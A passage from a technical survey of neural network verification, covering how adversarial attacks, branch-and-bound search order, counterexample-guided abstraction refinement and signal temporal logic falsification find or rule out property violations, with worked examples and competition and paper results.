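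SuperSimple stops after PGD and linear bounds, so its 2026 results come close to a controlled test of the fast early stages. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. Dividing its 1,007 counterexamples by the 3,164 instances the winner solved gives a p·q of about 0.32, so an attack is worth running if it takes less than about a third of V. Leaving out safeNLP lowers the threshold to about a sixth. With or without safeNLP, a short attack looks worthwhile, at least for the kind of problem people submit to this competition.

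The kind of attack matters as well. The table gives the counterexamples credited to four tools in 2026.

| Benchmark | Inputs | SuperSimple | n2v | NNV | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 38 | 38 | 47 | 47 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 662 | 644 | 645 | 662 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 33 | 32 | 12 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 35 | 35 | 10 | 38 |
| SoundnessBench | about 12,000 | 0 | 14 | none listed | 45 |

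On images, which have thousands of inputs, the two tools that used PGD found about three times as many failures as NNV, which used random sampling. This is expected, since random points cover a high-dimensional box very thinly, while a gradient gives a direction for every pixel at once. On ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, NNV found all 47 failures and the PGD tools found 38. NNV's exact calculation can also produce counterexamples, though, so sampling may not explain all of the difference.

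An attack's success rate on one family of networks is a poor guide to its success rate on another. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples deliberately hidden where PGD would have trouble reaching them, and SuperSimple found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

### Benchmarks that somebody has already attacked

Benchmark designers want problems that are neither trivial nor too hard to solve, so they often run a quick attack or proof attempt and discard the problems that this settles. This filtering changes p and q, and therefore how useful attacking first appears to be.

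The ViT benchmark, which tests small vision transformers (a type of image classifier), is an extreme case. It excludes nearly every image for which PGD found a counterexample using 100 steps and 1,000 restarts (up to 100,000 gradient steps per image), as well as the images that simple linear bounds could easily verify. No tool found a counterexample among the remaining 200 instances in 2025 or 2026. Because of this filtering, those results are not evidence that attacking transformers is a waste of time.

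The CIFAR-100 benchmark is biased in the other direction. Its designers removed the images that linear bounds could prove but kept some violated ones, about 18% of the set. In 2026, SuperSimple found 33 counterexamples on this benchmark and produced no proofs. The filtering makes the attack look indispensable and the bounds useless, because it removed the images on which basic bounds succeed.

A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that 1,000 instances include 700 properties that quick bounds can prove and 100 that are false, and that an attack finds counterexamples for 90 of the false ones. The attack again takes 2 seconds, and the proof tool takes 60 seconds on a false property.

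| Instances kept | Number | False | Found by the attack | Effect of attacking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | saves 3.4 s each |
| Easy proofs removed | 300 | 100 | 90 | saves 16 s each |
| Easy proofs and attack hits removed | 210 | 10 | 0 | loses 2 s each |

The networks and the attack are the same in all three rows. The last row assumes that the later attack finds nothing the filter missed, but a different attack might. This happened with ml4acopf, a power-grid benchmark. Its designers adjusted the size of the input changes and the violation threshold until their own simple PGD attack found nothing. SuperSimple also found nothing there in 2026, but α,β-CROWN found six counterexamples.

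Filtering out the failures also makes wrong proofs harder to notice. The CIFAR-100 designers kept their 18% of failures partly to catch unsound tools, and it worked. All 19 NNV answers that the organisers counted as wrong under the lenient 2025 scoring came from that benchmark. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be right every time, but the organisers had no way to tell because the ViT set contains no known counterexamples.

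Engineers who want to apply the cost rule should therefore estimate p and q from their own properties, before anyone has filtered them.

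## Searching for failures during the proof

When an attack finds nothing, either the property holds or the attack missed a failure. *Branch and bound*, the method behind most complete verifiers, can determine which. It splits the problem into parts, computes guaranteed bounds for each, and splits again any part whose bounds are inconclusive. Each inconclusive part can also be searched for a failure.

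### Splitting the running example

Take f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) again, with the claim that f ≤ 3 when both inputs are between −1 and 1. The simple bound of 4 from the first section comes from setting both hidden values to 2. No allowed input does this, because x1 + x2 = 2 and x1 − x2 = 2 require x1 = 2.

Splitting on the sign of x2 removes the impossible pair:

| Part | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | Bound on f |
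|---|---|---|---|
| x2 ≥ 0 | −1 to 2 | −2 to 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| x2 ≤ 0 | −2 to 1 | −1 to 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The two parts cover the whole square, so the claim holds.

Splitting inputs works well when there are only a few of them. Halving the range of every input to a 3,072-input image classifier would create 2^3072 parts, so verifiers for images split on neurons instead. Each split creates two parts, one where a chosen ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. The ReLU is linear in both, so it needs no approximation. Once the verifier has split every ReLU, the bounds are exact, so the search always finishes if it has enough time. The splits form a tree, with the original problem at the root and two branches below each split.

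The verifier can also use the bounds to find inputs where the claim might fail. Suppose the claim is f ≤ 1.5, and the gradient attack failed because all its starting points lay in the flat triangle where f is zero. The linear bound from the previous section is f ≤ x1 + 2, which is largest at x1 = 1. The verifier runs the network at (1, 0) and gets 2, so this input is a counterexample. If the claim is f ≤ 2.5, the same input satisfies it, but the bound's maximum of 3 is too high to prove the claim, so the verifier splits the problem and continues.

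### Why the order matters

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) explains that the search ends when it finds one violated part or has ruled out a violation in every part it explored. Suppose a problem has 1,000 parts and only one contains a failure. A verifier that checks them in random order will need about 500 checks on average to find the failure, while one that uses a good order might need only ten. If the property is true, the verifier has to check all 1,000 parts in any order. A good order should therefore speed up disproofs but have little effect on how long proofs take.

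### The likeliest wrong class first

Proving that a classifier's answer won't change can be split into one check for each wrong class. *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) starts with the class most likely to outscore the correct one. To rank the classes, the method first computes a guaranteed range for each class's score. A wrong class's *affinity* is its highest possible score minus the lowest possible score of the correct class. The verifier skips classes with negative affinity, since they can never outscore the correct class, and checks the others from highest affinity to lowest.

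This rule avoids the problem in the previous section's one-input classifier, where the attack got stuck pursuing class 1. Class 1 never scores above 0.95 and the correct class always scores 1, so class 1 has an affinity of −0.05 and the verifier skips it. Class 2 can score 1.4, so its affinity is 0.4 and the verifier checks it first.

Guo and colleagues added the rule to four existing verifiers and compared each with its original version on the first 100 test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The largest speed-up, 218-fold, came on a network for which the verifier DeepZ proved all 100 images robust, so none of the gain came from finding failures. The score ranges alone ruled out every wrong class, which cut the time from 2,362 seconds to 11.

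On another network, DeepZ also proved all 100 images at the smallest perturbation, and the rule cut its time from 136 seconds to 5. At a perturbation 25 times larger, DeepZ proved only 29 images, and the rule made it about 3% slower because it had to compute the ranges and then do nearly all the original work. (DeepZ is incomplete, so some of the other 71 images may be robust too.)

The results for Neurify show the effect of ordering more clearly, because that verifier already skipped impossible classes. The speed-up there was up to 4.55-fold. Guo and colleagues do not report violated and proved images separately for that test, but ordering cannot shorten a proof that has to cover every remaining class.

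### The most suspicious part first

Oliva, a verifier from 2025, ranks the parts of the tree themselves. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, give each unsettled part a score:

suspiciousness = λ · depth / K + (1 − λ) · p / p_min

p is the guaranteed lower bound on the margin, which is negative for an unsettled part, and p_min is the most negative bound. Depth is the number of splits so far, K is the number of ReLUs, and λ is set to 0.5. A very negative bound leaves more room for a failure. Depth matters because bounds get tighter with each split, so a part whose bound is still very negative after many splits is more likely to contain a real failure.

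In practice, the score depends mostly on the bound. In a network with 3,172 ReLUs, depth adds less than 0.005 to the score of a part reached after 30 splits, while the bound can add up to 0.5.

One version of Oliva always follows the most suspicious branch. Another sometimes picks a branch at random in case the scores are misleading, and does so less often as the search goes on. The team tested both on 690 robustness problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The baseline used the same bounds and the same rule for choosing neurons, but explored branches in the order they were created.

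The greedy version solved 539 problems and the baseline 276. Its median speed-up was 2.2 times, but individual results ranged from 81 times faster to 50 times slower. On violated problems that both methods solved, the median speed-up was about 2.5 times on one CIFAR-10 network and 3 times on another. On proved problems, the times were about equal. The largest gains came on problems where the baseline approached or exceeded the time limit.

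These problems favour a method that changes the order, because the team removed the problems where order could not matter. They did this by adjusting the size of the change allowed to each image until the baseline had to split at least once.

### Failures that gradient attacks miss

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, used the search tree only to look for counterexamples. They point out that verifiers usually split the part of the problem with the worst bound first, which produces a wide, shallow tree, but a failure may only show up after many splits. Oliva's score also favours the worst bound, so part of its gain over a first-come, first-served baseline may not carry over to verifiers that already prioritise the worst bound.

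BaB-Attack quickly reaches deep levels of the search tree. It keeps a limited number of parts of the search space, splits each several times, and draws the next set at random from the results. It never picks a part whose bound rules out a failure. It selects each of the rest with probability proportional to exp(−0.1 · bound), so a part with a bound of −12 is about 2.7 times as likely to be selected as one with a bound of −2.

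Two further searches use near misses, which are inputs that came close to violating the property. *Diving* fixes the state of each neuron that is active in nearly all near misses, or inactive in nearly all of them. *Neighbourhood search* starts from one near miss and fixes the state of every neuron except those whose states differ across the near misses. Both leave a much smaller problem, which BaB-Attack passes to a general-purpose solver that treats each ReLU as an on-off variable.

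The team ran three strong attacks on 10,000 test images for each of eight networks. Two of the attacks were forms of PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. It then kept the images that neither the attacks nor α,β-CROWN could settle. Only one of these images came from the two networks trained to be easy to verify, and 3,200 came from the other six.

BaB-Attack found failures for 88 of the 3,200, compared with 56 for the baseline, which gave the solver the whole problem at once. On one MNIST network, BaB-Attack found 32 failures in an average of 167 seconds each, while the solver found 20 and took 2,210 seconds on average. Of six further attacks that search the input space directly, the best found seven failures in total. These results cover only violated properties, because the team did not run BaB-Attack as a prover. It could be complete with backtracking, but visiting every part would usually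 take too long.

Most of these gains came from neighbourhood search rather than from ordering the tree. On the MNIST network with 32 failures, choosing parts at random found four and choosing them by their bounds found six. Adding neighbourhood search raised the total to 31, so near misses from a failed attack are worth saving.

### Choosing the split from a false alarm

The methods so far choose which part to examine next. A verifier also has to choose which neuron to split, and a false alarm can help with that. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, present DRG-BaB, a version of α,β-CROWN that works as follows:

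1. Find the input where the linear bound is worst. This takes almost no extra time, because each input simply goes to its upper or lower limit.
2. Run the real network on that input, and stop if it violates the property.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each neuron's straight-line upper limit lies above its true ReLU output at that input.
4. Multiply this gap by the neuron's weight in the bound, and split the neuron with the largest product.

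The method counts only the gap above the ReLU, because α,β-CROWN can already adjust the line below it without splitting.

For the claim f ≤ 2.5, the bound x1 + 2 is largest at x1 = 1, where it equals 3. The bound doesn't depend on x2, so the method sets x2 to its lower limit and tries (1, −1). The network outputs 2 there, so the point is not a counterexample. The first neuron's input and output are both 0, but its upper line (z + 2)/2 gives 1, a gap of 1. The second neuron's input and output are both 2, and its upper line also gives 2, so it has no gap. The method therefore splits the first neuron.

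If that neuron is inactive, f is at most 2. If it is active, the bound becomes 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which reaches 3 at (1, 1), and this time the second neuron accounts for the whole gap. Splitting the second neuron leaves either f = 2·x1 or f = x1 + x2. Neither can exceed 2, so the proof is complete.

Li and colleagues compared DRG-BaB with two other rules inside the same verifier. BaBSR uses the existing bounds to estimate how much each split would help, and FSB tries a shortlist of splits before choosing one. The table gives mean times in seconds.

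| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 9.80 | 7.07 | 10.27 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 25.18 | 30.90 | 19.61 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 40.66 | 29.37 | 26.11 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 8.53 | 9.64 | 8.40 |

DRG-BaB beats BaBSR on two of the four networks, and FSB has the lowest mean on three. On the Wide network, DRG-BaB is at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of problems, but a few very large searches raise its average. The results are not reported separately for violated and proved problems, so they cannot show whether false alarms help more with finding failures or with ruling them out.

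*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes FSB as the standard rule in α,β-CROWN. The paper's own method tries splits two levels deep near the top of the tree, and solved up to 57% more problems. One version scores a split as ab/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the numbers of other neurons it settles on each side. Settling five on each side scores 2.3, while settling nine on one side and one on the other scores only 0.8. A proof benefits from balance because the verifier has to finish both halves. A lopsided split can still work in a search for failures if one half leads to a counterexample.

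### Skipping parts that will not settle

Bounds usually improve with each split, so a path down the tree tends to stay unsettled up to some depth and then become settled. Most verifiers look for this boundary one split at a time. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes BMiner, which jumps ahead by applying several splits at once.

The faster of BMiner's two versions estimates the boundary from how quickly the bound is rising. If the bound is −6 at the root and −4 after four splits, it has risen by 0.5 per split and should reach zero after twelve splits in total. BMiner checks there, corrects its estimate, and narrows the range by repeatedly halving it. It then adds every branch it skipped to the list of parts to check, so the proof still covers everything.

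On 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, this version reduced the average time by 17% to 29%, depending on the network, compared with α,β-CROWN. The best case was 44.7% faster. The worst was 16.7% slower, because the search has to go back when it overshoots the boundary. Ren and colleagues do not separate these times by verdict, but the method mainly speeds up proofs, since a violated path may have no boundary to find.

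### Does looking for failures slow down proofs?

If the bounds and the splitting rule stay the same, a proof needs the same tree whatever order the parts are checked in, so ranking the parts adds only the time it takes to compute the ranks. Oliva's equal times on proved problems support this.

Its predecessor ABONN gives similar evidence. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same score but also gave rarely visited branches a bonus. On one MNIST network, ABONN took about as long as the baseline on proved problems and did better on violated ones. On one CIFAR-10 network, it was faster on both. The gain on proofs surprised the team, who suspect that the new order also led to better choices of neurons to split.

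The 500 problems in the BMiner study seem to show a much larger cost:

| Tool | Properties proved | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 |
| BMiner (faster version) | 373 | 12 |

Oliva found six times as many failures as α,β-CROWN but proved 22% fewer properties. The search order may not explain the gap, because the two tools compute their bounds differently. The choice of problems also matters. In Oliva's own study, its greedy version solved 539 of 690 problems and α,β-CROWN solved 307. In the BMiner study, which used the same five network designs and shares three authors with the Oliva study, Oliva solved 328 of 500 problems and α,β-CROWN solved 371.

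The same-engine tests are the better guide, and in them ordering barely slowed proofs. But even a small slowdown can outweigh the benefit when failures are rare. Suppose ordering makes disproofs 2.5 times faster and proofs 3% slower (the worst slowdown in the DeepZ tests), and that proofs and disproofs would otherwise take equally long. Ordering then saves time only if more than about 5% of the properties that reach the verifier are false.

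An initial attack lowers the share of remaining properties that are false. If 40% of all properties are false and the attack finds counterexamples to 90% of those, about 6% of the remaining properties are false, and ordering saves about as much time as it takes. If only 2% of all properties are false, the share falls to 0.2%, and ordering adds almost 3% to the total time. Extra searches such as diving can add far more time, because they do nothing to advance the proof of a true property.

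## Proving with a simplified network and refining it from false alarms

A verifier can shrink the network, try the proof on the smaller version, and restore detail only where a false alarm shows it is missing. This is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which computer scientists first developed for circuits and programs. Branch and bound, by contrast, keeps the whole network and splits the problem into parts.

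### The loop in model checking

In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, described the loop for model checking, which examines every state that a program or circuit can reach. Large designs have far too many states to examine one by one, so the method works with groups of states:

1. Group the states into a smaller abstract model. One group can lead to another if any state in the first can lead to any state in the second.
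2. Check the property on the abstract model. If it holds there, it holds for the real system, and the work is done.
3. If it fails, replay the counterexample on the real system. If the replay succeeds, report the failure.
4. If the counterexample is spurious, split one group so that it disappears, and go back to step 2.

Their small example is a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow, and the property to prove is that the light always returns to red. If the abstraction groups green and yellow together as "go", then "go" can follow "go", because green can change to yellow. The abstract light can therefore stay in "go" forever. The real light can't do this, so the alarm is false. Splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes it.

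As with any abstraction, a property proved for the abstract model also holds for the real system, because the abstract model allows everything the real one does. A violation may not carry over, because the grouping may have added the behaviour that causes it. This reasoning works only for properties about every behaviour, which are the kind the method accepts. It fails for claims that some behaviour is possible, such as the claim that the traffic light *can* avoid red forever, which is true in the abstraction but not of the real light.

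There are usually several ways to remove a false alarm. The method finds the first step where the replay fails and splits the group there. The best split would leave the fewest groups, but Clarke and colleagues proved that finding it is NP-hard, so they used a fast approximation. They tried the method on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory cells), which two other model checkers could not verify. Their program simplified 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables, refined the model three times and found a subtle error.

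Robert Kurshan's "localization reduction" had used false alarms in this way a few years earlier. It started with the variables closest to the property, let all the others take any value, and brought variables back when a counterexample proved spurious. It kept a variable completely or not at all, whereas Clarke and colleagues could keep part of the information about it.

### Merging neurons

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella brought the loop to neural networks in 2010. According to Elboher and colleagues, Pulina and Tacchella enclosed each neuron's smooth, S-shaped activation function in rectangles and refined the rectangles arbitrarily after a false alarm. The method handled only networks with a few dozen neurons.

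Elboher and colleagues shrink the network. They write the property as y ≤ c, where y is the network's single output (adding a few neurons can convert many other properties to this form). They then build a smaller network whose output is at least y for every allowed input. If the smaller network's output never exceeds c on these inputs, neither does y. If it exceeds c at some input, running the original network on that input shows whether y does too.

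Two neurons can merge only if they affect the output in the same direction. A single neuron may raise the output along one path and lower it along another, so the method first replaces it with copies. Each copy keeps all the incoming weights but only some of the outgoing ones. Afterwards, every neuron is either increasing (raising its value raises the output) or decreasing (raising its value lowers the output), and its outgoing weights are either all positive or all negative. A neuron may need up to four copies, but replacing it with them doesn't change the network's output.

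Neurons of the same type in the same layer can then merge. The merged neuron's outgoing weight is the sum of the old ones. Its incoming weight from each source is the larger of the old weights for increasing neurons and the smaller for decreasing ones. For example, −ReLU(2a) − ReLU(a) becomes −2·ReLU(a), which is never lower than the original.

The rule assumes that incoming values are not negative. ReLUs guarantee this everywhere except in the first hidden layer. Applying the rule without checking this assumption turns the earlier example, ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), into 2·ReLU(x1 + x2). At (1, −1), the merged network outputs 0 while the original outputs 2, so a proof on the merged network would be worthless. Shifting both inputs so their ranges start at zero makes the merger sound, but the merged network's maximum is then 8, four times the true maximum.

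### A false alarm with three neurons

Take two inputs a and b between 0 and 1, and the network

y = ReLU(2a − b) + ReLU(2a − 0.5b) + ReLU(2b − a),

with the claim y ≤ 5. All three neurons are increasing and have positive outgoing weights, so they can merge into one. The largest weight on a is 2 and the largest on b is 2, which gives

3·ReLU(2a + 2b).

The simplified network's output reaches 12 at (1, 1), so the claim fails for that network. The original network outputs 1 + 1.5 + 1 = 3.5 there, so this is a false alarm.

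Splitting off the third neuron leaves the first two merged:

2·ReLU(2a − 0.5b) + ReLU(2b − a).

This function is convex, so its maximum over the square is at a corner. The corner values are 0, 4, 2 and 4, so the output never exceeds 4 and the claim holds. The proof needed two neurons instead of three.

The choice of neuron to split off matters a great deal:

| Neuron split off | Simplified network | Maximum |
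|---|---|---|
| First | ReLU(2a − b) + 2·ReLU(2a + 2b) | 9 |
| Second | ReLU(2a − 0.5b) + 2·ReLU(2a + 2b) | 9.5 |
| Third | ReLU(2b − a) + 2·ReLU(2a − 0.5b) | 4 |

Elboher and colleagues use the false alarm to choose which neuron to split off. For each original neuron, they multiply the gap between its value and the merged neuron's value at the false alarm by the largest change in any of its incoming weights. At (1, 1) the merged neuron's value is 4 and the originals' are 1, 1.5 and 1, so the scores are 3 × 3 = 9, 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 and 3 × 3 = 9. The first and third neurons tie, and the published algorithm selects whichever it processes first. If that is the first neuron, the next check fails at (1, 1) again, and the next split restores the original network. The loop then takes three checks to prove what a single check of the original network would have proved.

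With a false claim, such as y ≤ 3.8, the single merged neuron again gives the spurious alarm at (1, 1), where the original network outputs only 3.5. Splitting off the third neuron gives a simplified network that reaches 4 at both (1, 0) and (1, 1), and a verifier may return either point. If it returns (1, 0), the claim is refuted, because the original network also outputs 4 there. If it returns (1, 1), the loop has to refine once more, back to the original network, before it finds a violation near (1, 0).

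A quick attack on the original network would usually have taken less computation. Gradient steps reach (1, 0) from any starting point where b is less than half of a. The false alarm at (1, 1) is a bad starting point, though, because it is a local maximum of y and the attack would stay there.

### Solved problems and running times

Elboher and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, using the verifier Marabou to check each simplified network. With a limit of 20 hours per problem, Marabou alone solved 35 of 90 problems, and Marabou with the method solved 58. On problems that both solved, the median time fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045.

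On 900 robustness problems for the same networks, the combination was usually far faster (a median of 0.026 seconds against 15.07) but solved fewer of them (805 against 893). Merging therefore helped greatly when a coarse network was enough, but sometimes made a solvable problem unsolvable.

Several teams tried to reduce this risk in 2022. In *Abstraction and Refinement*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) built NARv, a tool that needs at most two copies of each neuron instead of four. It can also *freeze* a neuron, replacing it with a constant upper bound on its value (or a lower bound, for a decreasing neuron). In the three-neuron example, freezing the first neuron at its maximum of 2 leaves a network whose output never exceeds 4.5, which proves y ≤ 5.

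Liu and colleagues also noticed that the order of mergers in neighbouring layers affects the resulting network. Undoing the mergers in the wrong order could leave a network that no longer covers the original, so NARv records which steps depend on which.

They ran NARv with two verifiers, Marabou and Planet, on a digit network with 512 hidden neurons and a CIFAR-10 network with 600, allowing ten hours per problem. The table totals the results over four sizes of input change and includes the two ACAS Xu tests for comparison.

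| Problems | Verifier | Solved alone | Solved with CEGAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 ACAS Xu properties (Elboher and colleagues) | Marabou | 35 | 58 |
| 900 ACAS Xu robustness (Elboher and colleagues) | Marabou | 893 | 805 |
| 100 digit images (Liu and colleagues) | Marabou | 69 | 95 |
| 100 digit images (Liu and colleagues) | Planet | 100 | 100 |
| 48 CIFAR-10 images (Liu and colleagues) | Marabou | 16 | 34 |
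| 48 CIFAR-10 images (Liu and colleagues) | Planet | 1 | 21 |

NARv sped up Marabou on hard problems. With the smallest change to the digit images, Marabou took an average of 100 seconds with NARv and 60 seconds alone. With the next larger change, it took an average of 972 seconds with NARv and 7,085 seconds alone.

Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied image networks in which each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer. Their tool, CNN-Abs, disconnects chosen neurons from their inputs and lets them take any value within guaranteed bounds. It then deletes every earlier neuron that no longer affects the output. In 900 runs on three networks that recognize digits, CNN-Abs solved 1.13 times as many problems as Marabou alone, and its average time on problems that both solved was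 15.7% lower.

*Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR* (Link, 2025), a thesis at RWTH Aachen, applies the loop to the calculation instead of the network. It uses *star sets*, which describe all the values a layer can take. A verifier can compute each neuron's effect on a star set exactly, which is slow, or approximately, which is fast but includes impossible values. Link's method begins with approximate steps throughout. When the result includes a violation that no input can produce, the method traces it back to the step that introduced it and recomputes that step exactly. Link reports that this can be faster than exact analysis alone and reaches the same definite answers.

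### When refinement ends and what it costs

The loop always terminates if the underlying verifier does. All the merging happens at the start and each later step undoes some of it, so for a finite network there can be only finitely many steps. Once all the merging is undone, the resulting network computes the same function as the original, so no counterexample can be spurious.

That guarantee allows for a lot of wasted work. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons in six layers, and copying can increase that to 1,200. Merging as far as possible leaves at most four neurons per layer, or 24 in all. Undoing all the merges could then take 1,176 splits, with a new proof attempt after each.

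Proof times grow irregularly as the network gains neurons, so the failed attempts may together take longer than the final one. They would take less time than the final one if every added neuron doubled the proof time. The fully refined network can also be four times the size of the one the user wanted to verify, so refining all the way can be worse than not simplifying.

In the test where Elboher and colleagues solved 58 problems instead of 35, the networks that settled the question were larger than the originals, averaging 385 neurons compared with 310, counting inputs and outputs. Liu and colleagues later reran the method on 900 robustness problems, with a larger input change than in their easiest test. The method's two versions solved 327 and 233 problems and ended with averages of 884 and 684 hidden neurons. NARv solved 886 and ended with an average of 229.

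False properties are especially likely to need the whole network. The loop can stop early on a true property, once the simplified network is accurate enough to prove it, but on a false one it has to continue until it finds a counterexample that also works on the original network. In the CNN-Abs tests, proofs mostly finished on small networks, while real counterexamples often appeared only after the tool had restored the original. CNN-Abs proved 61 properties on which Marabou alone ran out of time, but had no clear advantage on false ones. This is a good reason to attack the original network before simplifying it. An extension of the method similarly runs attacks inside the loop.

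*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher et al., 2022) tries to avoid long refinements by changing the property along with the network. In its example, the original network outputs 34x for x between 20 and 21, so its output lies between 680 and 714, and the property to prove is that the output is at most 800. The merged network outputs 70x, which is at least 1,400, so the ordinary loop raises a false alarm and goes straight back to the original network.

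Cohen and colleagues observe that merging has raised the output by at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 everywhere, so they can raise the limit by the same amount, to 1,486. The merged network's output never exceeds 1,470, which proves the claim.

The calculation uses the upper bound of 714 on the original network, which already proves y ≤ 800 without any merged network. More generally, for a property y ≤ c, let U be the upper bound on the original network and L the lower bound on the merged one, so that the new limit is c + L − U. The merged output is at least L everywhere, so it can stay within the new limit only if U ≤ c, which already proves the property.

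The tool, CEGARETTE-NN, finished 2,674 problems, compared with 1,618 for the version without the adjustment. Much of that gain probably came from the bounds. On the ACAS Xu problems, it finished 397 with simple interval bounds, the same number as the unadjusted version, and 851 with bounds that track how neurons depend on the inputs.

### Why the leading tools propagate bounds instead

The three-neuron example shows the appeal of bound propagation. The first and third neurons receive values between −1 and 2, so ReLU(z) is at most 2(z + 1)/3 for each. The second receives values between −0.5 and 2, so its ReLU is at most 0.8z + 0.4. Adding the three lines gives, with rounded coefficients,

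y ≤ 2.27a + 0.27b + 1.73 ≤ 4.27.

One pass proves y ≤ 5, with no merging, no false alarm and no choice of neuron to split off.

Hardware widens the gap because bound propagation is mostly matrix arithmetic, which suits graphics processors. Li and colleagues, who developed DRG-BaB, note that these processors can bound thousands of parts of a problem at once. Linear program solvers, like the one at the core of Marabou, typically run on CPUs. The CEGAR loop also has to find each counterexample before it can select the next check.

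Each split in branch and bound tends to tighten the bounds, whereas the error from merging weights stays the same until the merge is undone. Merging also requires knowing whether each neuron raises or lowers the output, which is straightforward for fully connected ReLU networks but not for every architecture in the competitions.

The loop itself has survived the change of abstraction. Li and colleagues describe branch and bound as a form of CEGAR, in which the linear bounds are the abstraction and splitting a neuron is the refinement. (DRG-BaB uses the spurious counterexample to choose that neuron, as the previous section described.)

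Merging neurons may still help when a small network is useful in itself. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* uses merging in the verifier CORA to write proofs about a smaller network, since proofs about the full one can be enormous. CORA merges neurons with similar bounds and builds the next layer so that its possible values include all the original ones. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses the same construction to find provable explanations, which are sets of input features that guarantee the network's answer even when the other features change.

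Neuron merging and bound propagation could also be combined. NARv already gets its neuron bounds from a propagation tool, and Liu and colleagues suggest trying such tools first on easy problems. In principle, α,β-CROWN could serve as the verifier inside the refinement loop. Elboher and colleagues and the teams that followed them in 2022 measured their gains against Marabou, Planet or one another, so their results do not show whether merging would help a tool that already bounds the full network quickly.

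## Searching simulations for failures of a neural controller

The verifiers in the last three sections examine a network by itself. A neural controller works in a loop with a machine. It reads measurements, sends a command, and then receives new measurements that depend partly on that command. Its requirements usually concern the whole run, such as whether a car stays below a speed limit, and the rest of the machine may exist only as a simulation program that no verifier can analyze. Engineers can still run the simulation and search for failures. They write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), compute how close each run came to violating it, and adjust the input signal until a run fails.

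### Turning a run into one number

The robustness value of a run is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The computation starts from simple comparisons and combines them with minimum and maximum:

| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| speed ≤ 120, at one moment | 120 − speed |
| not A | minus the value of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
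| always A, within a time window | the smallest value of A in the window |
| eventually A, within a time window | the largest value of A in the window |

"A implies B" means "not A, or B", so its value is the larger of −A and B.

The rules also apply to formulas inside other formulas. Suppose a signal x takes the values 3, 1, −2 and 0.5 at four successive moments. The formula "always x ≥ 0" takes the smallest of these values, −2, so it fails. A weaker requirement says that at each of the first three moments, x must be at least zero either then or one moment later. The larger values in the three pairs are 3, 1 and 0.5, and the smallest is 0.5, so the same run passes.

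### Describing the signal with a few numbers

The ARCH-COMP competition samples signals every 0.01 seconds, so a 50-second throttle signal contains about 5,000 values, far too many to search freely. The search usually sets the signal's value at only a few moments, called *control points*, and fills in the rest with constant steps, straight lines or a smooth curve.

In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) use the competition's automatic-transmission model as an example. Its inputs are a throttle between 0 and 100 and a brake between 0 and 325. They set seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, evenly spaced over 50 seconds, so each candidate input is a list of ten numbers. The requirement, AT1, is that speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Its robustness value is 120 minus the highest speed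 in that window.

| Throttle at the seven control points | Highest speed in the first 20 s | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 119.6 | +0.42 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 120.2 | −0.21 |

The brake is zero in both runs. The first run also exceeds 120, but only after the window ends, so it satisfies the requirement. Its third throttle point is at 16.7 seconds and its fourth at 25, so the throttle is already closing in the last few seconds of the window. Raising only the fourth point to 100 would keep the throttle fully open until 25 seconds and cause the same failure as in the second run.

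This transmission has an ordinary controller instead of a neural one. A falsifier that only runs simulations handles both in the same way.

### Choosing the next run

Random sampling draws each control point uniformly from its range, regardless of earlier results. Every other method chooses the next run using earlier results or some knowledge of the machine.

Simulated annealing makes a random change to the current input. It always keeps a change that lowers the robustness value, and it keeps a change that raises the value by d with probability exp(−d/T). The "temperature" T falls during the search. A change that raises the value by 0.5 has a 61% chance of being kept at T = 1 but only a 0.7% chance at T = 0.1. Accepting such changes early helps the search escape from local minima. The competition tool ATheNA uses this method.

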